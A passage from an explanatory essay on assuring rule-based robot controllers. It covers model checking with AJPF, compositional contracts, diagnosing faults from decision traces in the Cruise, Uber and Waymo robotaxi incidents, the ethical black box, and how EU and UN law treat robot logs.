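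With three tasks, the researchers stopped the check after a week. They then restricted the test environment to consistent comparisons, so that if task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, task 1 is also better than task 3. This left 1,708,076 states, and checking each property took 64 to 76 hours. They needed the same restriction to prove that the module always selects a task, because AJPF had quickly found circular comparisons in which no task was best.

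AJPF works on Java, so the researchers checked an automatic translation of the Python rules and treated the surrounding Python code as part of the environment. The result is therefore narrower than a proof about the robot's software. The researchers argue that checking three tasks is enough because the planner generates three, but the module adds those to the tasks it already has, and it compared five in the experiments with a human in danger. Each property concerns only a pair of tasks, so the result probably extends to five, but proving that would take a separate argument.

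### The right reasons

Bremner and colleagues claim that one can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, though they accept that nobody can show that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world. In the specification, engineers therefore replace "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Dennis and colleagues point out that this makes a proof feasible because the engineers don't have to model the physical world. The approach also suits a program that replaces a human pilot or operator, when the question is whether the program would make the same decisions as a person with the same information.

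A proof of this kind can cover what an agent tries to do when it can't control the outcome. In the rescue example, a second robot lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. The researchers couldn't prove that the robot would ever believe the person was free, because the sensors might never report it. But they did prove that if the robot believed a person was at some position, it would eventually form an intention to free them or believe they were already free.

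Still, "the right reasons" is a generous description, because AJPF can prove only that the agent's actions fit its beliefs in the way the specification requires, not that those beliefs have a sound basis. If the warehouse robot's detector misses a person standing 0.4 m away, R1's guard is false and the robot keeps moving. It has still met the specification, which requires it to stop only when it believes that somebody is that close. A robot with its camera unplugged would meet the specification too. We wouldn't normally say that a driver who never looked at the road had acted for the right reasons, even if everything she did was consistent with her beliefs.

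*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) already showed the gap between a robot's beliefs and the world. Dennis and colleagues modelled a robot on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk into it. They proved that the robot always reached its target, but couldn't prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and a human. They could prove a narrower property: if the robot believes that a particular human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

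The grid model also predicted the behaviour of physical robots poorly. In the model, one of the two humans never fell into the hole. The earlier experiments on which the model was based used small wheeled robots for all the parts, and the rescuing robot saved at least one "human" in only about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Bremner and colleagues later reported that probabilities calculated from the grid model were very different from the experimental results.

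### Separate assurance for perception

Defenders of these proofs can reply that engineers should check perception separately and then combine the results. For example, if the rescue robot's sensors and motors work correctly and the trapped person stays still, the proof about the robot's beliefs implies that it will actually find the person. If the person moves, the argument fails, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other.

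Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, develop this idea for robots built with the Robot Operating System. Each software component has a contract, consisting of an assumption about its inputs (A) and a guarantee about its outputs (G). The simplest rule for combining two components is:

if A₁ → **F** G₁, G₁ → A₂ and A₂ → **F** G₂, then A₁ → **F** G₂.

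If each component meets its contract, and the first component's guarantee satisfies the second's assumption, then correct input to the first eventually leads to correct output from the second. Engineers can check each component with a different method. For example, the researchers expect them to test learned components and use mathematical proof for a planner. The researchers applied the approach to a rover that inspects a nuclear site.

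In the warehouse, the detector's contract might guarantee that it reports the distance to any person in view to within 0.2 m. Somebody who is actually 0.45 m away could then appear to be 0.65 m away, so R1 would not apply, and a proof about the robot's beliefs alone would not reveal the problem. The engineer would have to raise R1's threshold to 0.7 m to make the robot stop whenever a person is nearer than 0.5 m, and raise it further to allow for delays.

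Nobody can give an unconditional guarantee for a learned detector. Tests might show that it finds 999 people out of 1,000, but the rule above requires the guarantee to hold every time. Dennis and colleagues suggest working towards probabilistic theorems, such as a result that holds 97% of the time if the sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time. Such theorems would have to account for errors that occur together, because a detector that misses a crouching person in one image will probably miss them in the next ten.

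Luckcuck and colleagues also provide a tool, Vanda, which turns the guarantees into monitors that check the components' messages while the robot runs. These can detect when a component breaks its contract, if the breach shows in its messages. But a monitor that reads only the detector's output can't detect that the detector has missed a person. For that, the robot would need another source of information, such as a laser scanner.

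### The number of cases

Twelve states fit in a small table, but each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of states. Thirty such beliefs give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, states. In the three-task check of the ethical robot, AJPF processed six or seven states a second. At that rate, it would need about five years to process 1.07 billion states.

This estimate is pessimistic. Dennis and colleagues describe AJPF as very slow, partly because it executes the real code, and they have looked at exporting its models to other checkers. Some properties also need no enumeration. R1 is at the top of the list, so the controller selects it whenever its guard is true, whatever the other 29 beliefs are. The charging requirement cannot be checked this way, because it depends on how several rules interact over time.

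Testing has a worse problem, because testers have to try paths through a program rather than states. Imagine a BDI program in which the agent can pursue each goal with either of two plans. Each plan contains two smaller goals, except at the lowest level, where it contains a single action. If actions can fail, a failed action makes its plan fail, and the agent then tries the other plan for that goal. The number of possible paths grows as follows:

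| Levels of goals | Plans in the program | Paths if no action fails | Paths if any action can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 552 |
| 3 | 42 | 128 | about 27 billion |

Even a program with only 42 plans has more paths than any team could test. A model checker has an advantage because many paths lead to the same state, and it needs to examine what happens after that state only once. In the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) concluded that testing and simulation alone could not ensure that autonomous robots were correct or provide enough evidence to certify them.

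When there are too many states even for a model checker, engineers have to simplify something. For one satellite property, the researchers let only one of the three thrusters fail, because including the others made the check too large. Luckcuck and colleagues describe earlier work on an inspection rover, in which a model checker couldn't verify the planner on grids larger than 4 by 4. The researchers switched to a method based on mathematical proof, which covered grids of any size, but they had to apply it to a more abstract version of the planner that may have been less accurate.

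### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can prove some properties of neural networks too. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, and if it is small and has a few numerical inputs, software can calculate limits on its output over a range of inputs. The software might prove that a network's speed output is zero whenever its distance input is below 0.5 m.

A vision-language-action model is much harder to prove correct, partly because it has billions of weights and partly because its input is camera images. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a person nearer than 0.5 m. Engineers could instead try to prove that small changes to one particular image don't change the robot's command, but the proof would cover only images almost identical to that one, not images of a different person in the aisle. It is therefore unsurprising that developers in 2026 are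 expected to test learned components rather than prove them correct. A rule-based robot with a learned detector has the same problem in recognising people, but engineers can still prove that it will stop once the detector reports that somebody is too close.

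## Debugging and accident investigation

When a rule-based robot does something wrong, an engineer can use the trace to find out which part failed. The robot may have had a false belief, followed a bad rule, ranked its rules badly or failed to carry out its own command. Each fault leaves different evidence:

| Fault | What the engineer finds | Warehouse example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong belief | A recorded belief conflicts with other evidence of what was there | The log has the nearest person at 1.6 m, but she was at 0.4 m |
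| Wrong rule | The beliefs are true and the right rule won, but its action was unsuitable | R2 slows the robot so abruptly that the crate slides off |
| Wrong priority | The beliefs are true and a better rule's guard was true, but another rule outranked it | R2 outranks R3 until the battery is flat |
| Failed execution | The command was right, but the robot's measured movement doesn't match it | R1 commands a stop, but worn brakes let the robot roll on |

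The warehouse robot's sample log entry would not show a failed execution, because it contains only the speed the controller commanded. An engineer also needs the speed the wheels reached, and Winfield and colleagues' draft standard for a robot's flight recorder has separate fields for the two. The engineer should also recompute the guards from the recorded beliefs, since a mismatch would point to a bug in the controller itself.

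In that sample entry, R2 slowed the robot to 0.3 m/s because the controller had estimated that the nearest person was 1.6 m away. Suppose the robot ran into a worker just over a second later, while she was crouching to pick something up. Security camera footage shows that she was 0.4 m in front of the robot when the controller wrote the entry. The rules worked as written for a person at 1.6 m, so the failure was in perception. The engineer can then use the timestamp in the entry to find the front camera's image. Perhaps the detector found a man standing 1.6 m away and missed the woman's helmet at the bottom edge of the picture.

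This diagnosis also helps the company avoid an inadequate repair. Raising R1's threshold from 0.5 m to 2 m would have stopped the robot in this case, but only because the man happened to be there. The robot would still run into a worker crouching alone.

Nobody could have found the fault from this entry alone, because its fields are all consistent with one another. The engineer discovered that one of them was false only by checking the security camera.

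### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 6 m with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached.

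Exponent traced the second movement to an error in locating the impact. The car's collision detection system estimated where the car had been hit from the tracked position of the object just before contact. The laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, and the system wrongly registered a side impact. It therefore treated the collision as less severe, and the car began pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. By then the car had also stopped consistently recognising her as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect the response because the system treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person.

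The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have pulled over without moving. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not treat the location as a place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The trapped pedestrian impeded its movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The software classified this as a malfunction and stopped the car, still without recognising that anyone was underneath.

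Exponent describes the model that predicted other road users' paths as based on deep learning. The choice between pulling over and stopping, however, seems to have followed a written rule. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), it depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent calls this a "collision protocol", but neither its published analysis nor the recall report says explicitly that people wrote it as rules, and the analysis's section on it is heavily redacted.

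According to Exponent, the main fault was that the car misidentified the impact, because it would have made an emergency stop if it had correctly identified a frontal impact. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also criticises the car's response, arguing that a car which has probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should at least need a remote operator's approval before it moves again. The remote staff connected when the car was already pulling over. Koopman's objection seems right even if Cruise could have made the collision detector much better, since a rule that moves a car after an impact should allow for mistakes about where the impact was.

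Koopman also found a problem that no check of the car's beliefs would have revealed. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. The learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed or otherwise protect the pedestrian.

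The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. In the filing, Cruise listed the description of the cause as "not reported" and gave the remedy as an update to the collision detection subsystem that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Because that subsystem both detected collisions and selected the response, a reader can't tell from the filing whether Cruise corrected the collision detection, the rule for responding, or both.

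### The Uber collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had detected and done. The following table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

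| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | stationary, or along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer round her |
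| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | audible alert, plan to slow gradually |

The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which was early enough. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

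When the software finally recognised an emergency, it began a programmed one-second delay called "action suppression", which Uber had added to stop false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began, and the operator was looking down towards her phone. The car covered about 19 m in that second. Even after the delay it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if the permitted braking could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit the pedestrian.

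The classifier was presumably a trained network, as is usual in self-driving software, but the delay, the limits on braking and the decision to drop earlier positions were explicit design choices. One written procedure turned a series of unstable classifications into wrong predictions of where the woman was going, and another then delayed the response. An investigator who found only that the car had misclassified her might blame the classifier for everything.

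After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision. Removing the delay alone would have achieved less, because the software also limited how quickly deceleration could increase, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, a car that isn't yet braking needs 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which reduces the time to 0.35 seconds.

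In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so this is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary at higher speeds.

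The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Test operators told investigators they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. Uber could therefore have foreseen the situation, but investigators could not learn from the car's log why nobody had planned for it.

### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

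Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since filed several recalls with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The descriptions of what went wrong in those filings give some idea of how much an outsider can diagnose without the trace.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a risk that cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first fault is a wrong priority and the second is a wrong belief, and they need different repairs. The remedy Waymo described covers both, with software to keep cars out of the zones and detect when they are inside one, plus additional operating procedures. NHTSA put the number of affected vehicles at up to 3,871.

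In another case, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on faster roads. This suggests that perception had worked and the choice of response was at fault. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that, as a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while engineers worked on the software. A company can take such measures before it has found or corrected the faulty part.

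The school bus recall shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The filing also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, an aim that may have conflicted with waiting for the bus. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now outperformed human drivers in such situations. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates. The NTSB later opened an investigation that includes incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, after all the recalled vehicles had received the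 update.

### The ethical black box

Outsiders could diagnose such faults better if robots kept a standard record of their decisions. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should have an "ethical black box". Winfield and colleagues later wrote a draft standard for it, covering robots that interact directly with people (social robots).

The recorder stores a description of the robot, including its manufacturer and the name and contact details of a responsible person. It also keeps an index of its contents and operational records, which can include motor commands and positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound clips, instructions from users, and the robot's replies and decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The designers hoped that robots would also use these records to answer questions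 about their actions, but acknowledged that letting a robot read its own recorder would break this one-way rule.

A recorder could meet the draft's requirements and still be useless to an investigator. Operational records need only contain times, the size of the record and a checksum; everything about what the robot sensed, decided or did is optional. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. At the default rate of one record every two seconds, a recorder with room for 400 records would hold about 13 minutes, so somebody has to secure the data soon after an accident. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped and set off again in 1.83 seconds, so a recorder running at that rate could have missed the stop.

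The designers' research project, RoboTIPS, planned to try the recorder in staged accidents, with volunteers playing the witnesses and investigators. Such a trial can test whether investigators can explain an accident from the recorder's data, but not whether a company would hand over that data after a real accident. The draft doesn't specify who may read the records.

The Cruise case shows why access to recordings matters. The car recorded the dragging on video, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise intended to let the full video "speak for itself" and never pointed out the dragging. In three of the briefings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

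Even in the published investigation, Exponent relied on data and software that Cruise provided. It inspected the recordings in person, but stated that it could not guarantee that the material was accurate or complete. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. Outsiders can't check the technical findings against the original data, though none of this shows that the findings are wrong.

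In the Tempe case, the NTSB also relied on Uber for the record of what the software had detected and planned, but it could partly check Uber's data. The car was a modified Volvo with its own recording modules, and investigators confirmed that the Volvo and Uber data on the car's movement agreed. The Volvo data couldn't confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman. Unless investigators have a legal right to the original records, or a second source such as the warehouse's security camera, they have to trust the company whose robot caused the accident.

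### Correcting the rules

An engineer who finds a bad rule can often change it in a few minutes. It takes much longer to find out what else the change affects, because whether a rule applies depends on the rules around it.

Suppose the warehouse company responds to the accident with the crouching worker by adding a rule at the top of the list that stops the robot if the laser scanner detects anything within 0.5 m. This would have protected her. But the robot has to get closer than that to a shelf to collect an order and to the charger to recharge. It would now stop just short of both and stay there, so R3 and R4 could no longer achieve their purpose, even though nobody had edited them.

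The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation had this kind of difficulty on a much larger scale. From around 1980 it used an expert system called R1, later renamed XCON, to check customers' orders and work out how the components should fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had developed the program, which began with fewer than a thousand rules. By 1987 it had more than six thousand, and about half of them changed every year, largely because Digital kept introducing new products. XCON still produced satisfactory results, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to modify.

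Conflict resolution, the method of choosing among applicable rules, made this harder. XCON used the programming language OPS5, which prefers rules that match the most recently stored facts and, if that doesn't decide the matter, rules with more conditions. A programmer who added a condition to make a rule apply less often could therefore also make OPS5 choose it over a rule that used to take priority. Changing the facts that one rule stored could affect which rules applied next. Programmers could read each rule, but they couldn't tell from any single rule the order in which the rules would run.

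Defenders of rule-based systems can reply that this is an argument for better organisation. Digital's engineers began rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, which grouped rules by task and made the order of steps explicit. Programmers had previously hidden that order in the rules' conditions. In the warehouse, the company could separate the destination rules from the speed rules, as in the earlier repair to the charging fault. A change to R2's threshold then couldn't alter where the robot goes. This would limit the damage a change can do but not eliminate it. The new scanner rule, for example, would be in the speed group and would still stop the robot short of the charger.

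Regression tests can catch that mistake. Engineers repeat these tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. Each entry in the trace can serve as one, and at ten cycles a second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 entries. A program can apply the new rules to the recorded beliefs in each entry and list every cycle in which the selected rule is different. For the scanner rule, the list would include a stop at every shelf and at the charger, which an engineer would notice before the robot went back to work.

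The engineer can't run this test on the new guard, the part the company most needs to check, unless the scanner kept its own recordings. The controller's old log contains no scanner distances, because no rule used them. The log also can't show what would have happened after the new rules chose a different action. To find that out, the engineer needs a simulation, like the one Uber ran of the Tempe crash, or a supervised trial in the aisles.

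## What the law requires robots to record

None of the laws discussed below requires that a robot's action be traceable to a rule. Several require robots to log events, and some also require that people can understand what the robot does. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard, comes closest to requiring recorded reasons. Product liability law doesn't require a trace either, but a missing or unintelligible record can cost the manufacturer money.

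### When the AI Act covers a robot

The main logging duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, so a robot must contain an AI system to be covered by them. According to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions. The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, so the warehouse robot's five rules are probably outside the act, but its trained person detector is an AI system. Elaborate rule-based programs, such as a BDI agent, may also count even if people wrote every line, because a list of AI technologies that the EU added to the act in 2026 begins with symbolic AI, expert systems and knowledge-based systems.

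An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that needs an independent assessment under certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one. Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the act, such as recognising emotions. A care robot that inferred sadness from a patient's face would probably be high-risk for the second reason.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product law. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a care robot before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For robots intended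 for public authorities, manufacturers and users have until August 2030 to comply.

The omnibus also removed machinery, which includes warehouse robots, from the direct scope of the act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the act's articles on logging, transparency, human oversight and the retention of logs by manufacturers, among others. The omnibus doesn't tell the Commission to carry over the duties of companies that use high-risk systems, or the right to an explanation.

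Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that workers can die if an AI safety component fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Nobody can yet say exactly what a warehouse robot's detector will have to log from August 2028.

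### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must provide "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system that suits its intended purpose. They must record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use, but the article doesn't mention rules or reasons.

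The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a face in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. Even there, the log doesn't have to show why the system matched two faces.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. If the care robot reported "sadness: 0.82", the hospital would need to know what the number meant and how often it was wrong. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it. Staff could override or stop the robot without knowing which rule or weights had produced its output.

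Article 19 requires manufacturers, and Article 26 requires users, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. This minimum is short if an injury leads to a lawsuit.

Article 86 gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation relies on a system from the Annex III list to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The worker who asks why the warehouse robot braked has no such right. She might have one if her employer used AI to rate staff by how often they held up the robots, and dismissed her because of her score. The employer would then have to explain the dismissal rather than the braking.

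### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a "tracing log" of interventions in the machine and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. Unlike the trace of a rule-based controller, it does not have to record the machine's individual actions.

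A related provision requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. If someone lowered R2's threshold from 2 m to 1.5 m, the warehouse robot would have to keep evidence of the change. The record would help an investigator establish which rules the robot had on the day of an accident, but not which of them applied.

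The regulation comes closer to requiring a trace for machines whose control systems have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with some autonomy. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must make it possible to record "data on the safety related decision-making process" and keep that data for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".

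The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it isn't clear which robots these stricter provisions cover. The warehouse robot's rules stay the same until somebody edits them. Its detector learned from examples, but if the manufacturer froze the weights before delivery, the detector doesn't change in use either. A narrow reading of the term would exempt even a robot controlled entirely by a frozen neural network from the duty to record its decisions. A broad reading would cover any safety function that depends on a trained network, including the warehouse robot's response to people.

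Where the duty applies, keeping a rule trace for a year isn't difficult. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, produces 72 million entries. At 500 bytes each, they take up 36 GB, which fits on a memory card. The camera images would need far more space, and it's unclear whether the "data on" the decision-making process that the manufacturer must keep includes them.

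Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation therefore gives an injured worker no right to see them, and she would have to rely on product liability law.

### Evidence in a product liability case

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), entitles people to compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December that year. It would not cover damage to the crate that slid off the warehouse robot, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. But the crouching worker whom the robot hit could claim for her injuries.

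The claimant would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, although the manufacturer might hold most of the evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an "easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate. Because this is up to the court, the law firm CMS overstates the text a little when it reads it as a duty to prepare a summary for the claimant, work that independent experts have usually done.

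The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The claimant shows that the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of harm she suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use.

A further presumption can apply even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. If the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its causal link to the harm, for example because the technology is complex, she only needs to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

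A manufacturer that has a log and withholds it therefore risks losing the case. The outcome is less clear if it never kept a log or deleted it. The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the first presumption probably wouldn't apply. The worker could argue that the missing log breached the Machinery Regulation, but the manufacturer could reply that the recording duty exists to demonstrate conformity, not to protect anyone from a collision. She might do better to argue that proving a defect had become excessively difficult. If the court agreed and presumed a defect, the manufacturer would have to rebut the presumption without a record of what its robot did.

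A manufacturer could get into this position without breaking any rule on retention. The worker has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and whom to sue. By the time she sues, the manufacturer may have deleted a record that it had to keep for only one year. A cautious company would keep the data from any collision for much longer than that.

An unintelligible record can hurt the manufacturer too. Suppose a learned policy had controlled the robot, and the manufacturer disclosed the camera images, the network's weights and the speed commands. Even with full disclosure, the worker's expert might be unable to show what had gone wrong. The further presumption addresses this kind of difficulty. With the rule trace, the expert would only need to compare the recorded distance of 1.6 m with the 0.4 m in the security footage. The manufacturer would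 avoid an argument about complexity, but it would also have given the worker good evidence that the detector had missed her.

The trace is more useful to the manufacturer when its robot was not at fault. Suppose R1 had commanded a stop but the robot kept rolling because the warehouse company had let the brakes wear out. The log would show the command and the speed the wheels reached, which would help the manufacturer argue that the robot was probably sound when it was sold. The directive does not allow this defence when the defect is in software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. If version 3.2 of the rules had introduced a bad threshold a year after the sale, the manufacturer would still be liable, and the version number in the log would help the worker prove it.

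### Recorders in automated cars

The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary cars, which have separate rules. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It requires a recorder that logs events such as the driver switching the system on, the system asking the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Each record contains the date and time and, where appropriate, a reason. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version in use.

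These reasons come from fixed categories. The recorder might show that the system asked the driver to take over because it had failed, or because the driver was unavailable. This helps establish whether the person or the software was driving, which is the recorder's main purpose. The recorder doesn't have to record which objects the software had detected when it braked or which rule made it brake, so it would not have revealed most of what the NTSB found about the Uber crash. UN negotiators have since drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general.

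Traffic law deals more with what a car did than with why. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, California law has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The officer needs grounds for alleging a violation but doesn't need to know why the car committed it. A trace might later help the company find the rule or belief responsible, or contest the notice if the trace could show that the car acted legally.

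### Scoring the warehouse robot under IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Its draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the person who receives it. To make this testable, it sets out what each level requires for each of its five groups, from users to expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether the feature required for a level is demonstrably present. Winfield and colleagues give these shortened versions for robots:

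| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a device that records the robot's surroundings for playback |
| 2 | an interactive visualisation or simulation | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | a "why did you just do that?" function | a log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
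| 4 | a "what would you do if…?" function | a log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | not defined | tools for visualising the log |

A robot can meet any one of the levels for users without meeting the others. If the warehouse robot comes with a good manual, it meets level 1. It doesn't meet level 3, because workers have no way to ask it a question, even though its log contains the answer. The manufacturer could add a function that answers by selecting the relevant facts from the latest log entry. For level 4, it could add one that applies the robot's rules to a hypothetical set of beliefs and reports the result.

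The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot can't reach level 4 without also meeting level 3. The robot's log contains the reasons for every decision, as level 4 requires. But level 3 requires the log to follow an existing open or industry standard, and the warehouse entry uses the manufacturer's own format. The robot therefore scores 2, if it also stores its camera images and measured wheel speeds. A strict assessor might give it 0, since a front camera can't record everything around it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no suitable logging standard existed for robots in general. The draft for an ethical black box was meant to fill that gap.

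A lower score than expected isn't necessarily a fault in the standard, since a common format would let an investigator read logs from many manufacturers with the same tools. But the score doesn't reflect that an investigator could learn much more from this robot's log than from another level 2 log that contained only sensor readings and motor commands. A manufacturer has to adopt a standard format before it can get credit for recording reasons.

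The level a robot needs should depend on an assessment of its risks, and the standard doesn't fix it. Winfield and colleagues imagine a hospital cleaning robot whose investigators would need only level 3, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. That seems too relaxed, because the warehouse robot has only five rules and doesn't learn either, yet without the reasons in its log, it would be hard to find out why it had never gone to the charger.

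A robot conforms to the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to say only that a robot is "compliant", and want manufacturers to report the level it reaches for each group.

### Rule traces and learned policies under the same texts

A manufacturer could use the warehouse robot's rule trace as part of its evidence under each of these instruments. In most cases, it could also satisfy the text with a well-logged learned policy:

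| Instrument | What the rule trace provides | What else the manufacturer needs | Could a logged learned policy satisfy the text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | the beliefs and decisions around a risky event | monitoring that uses the log | yes |
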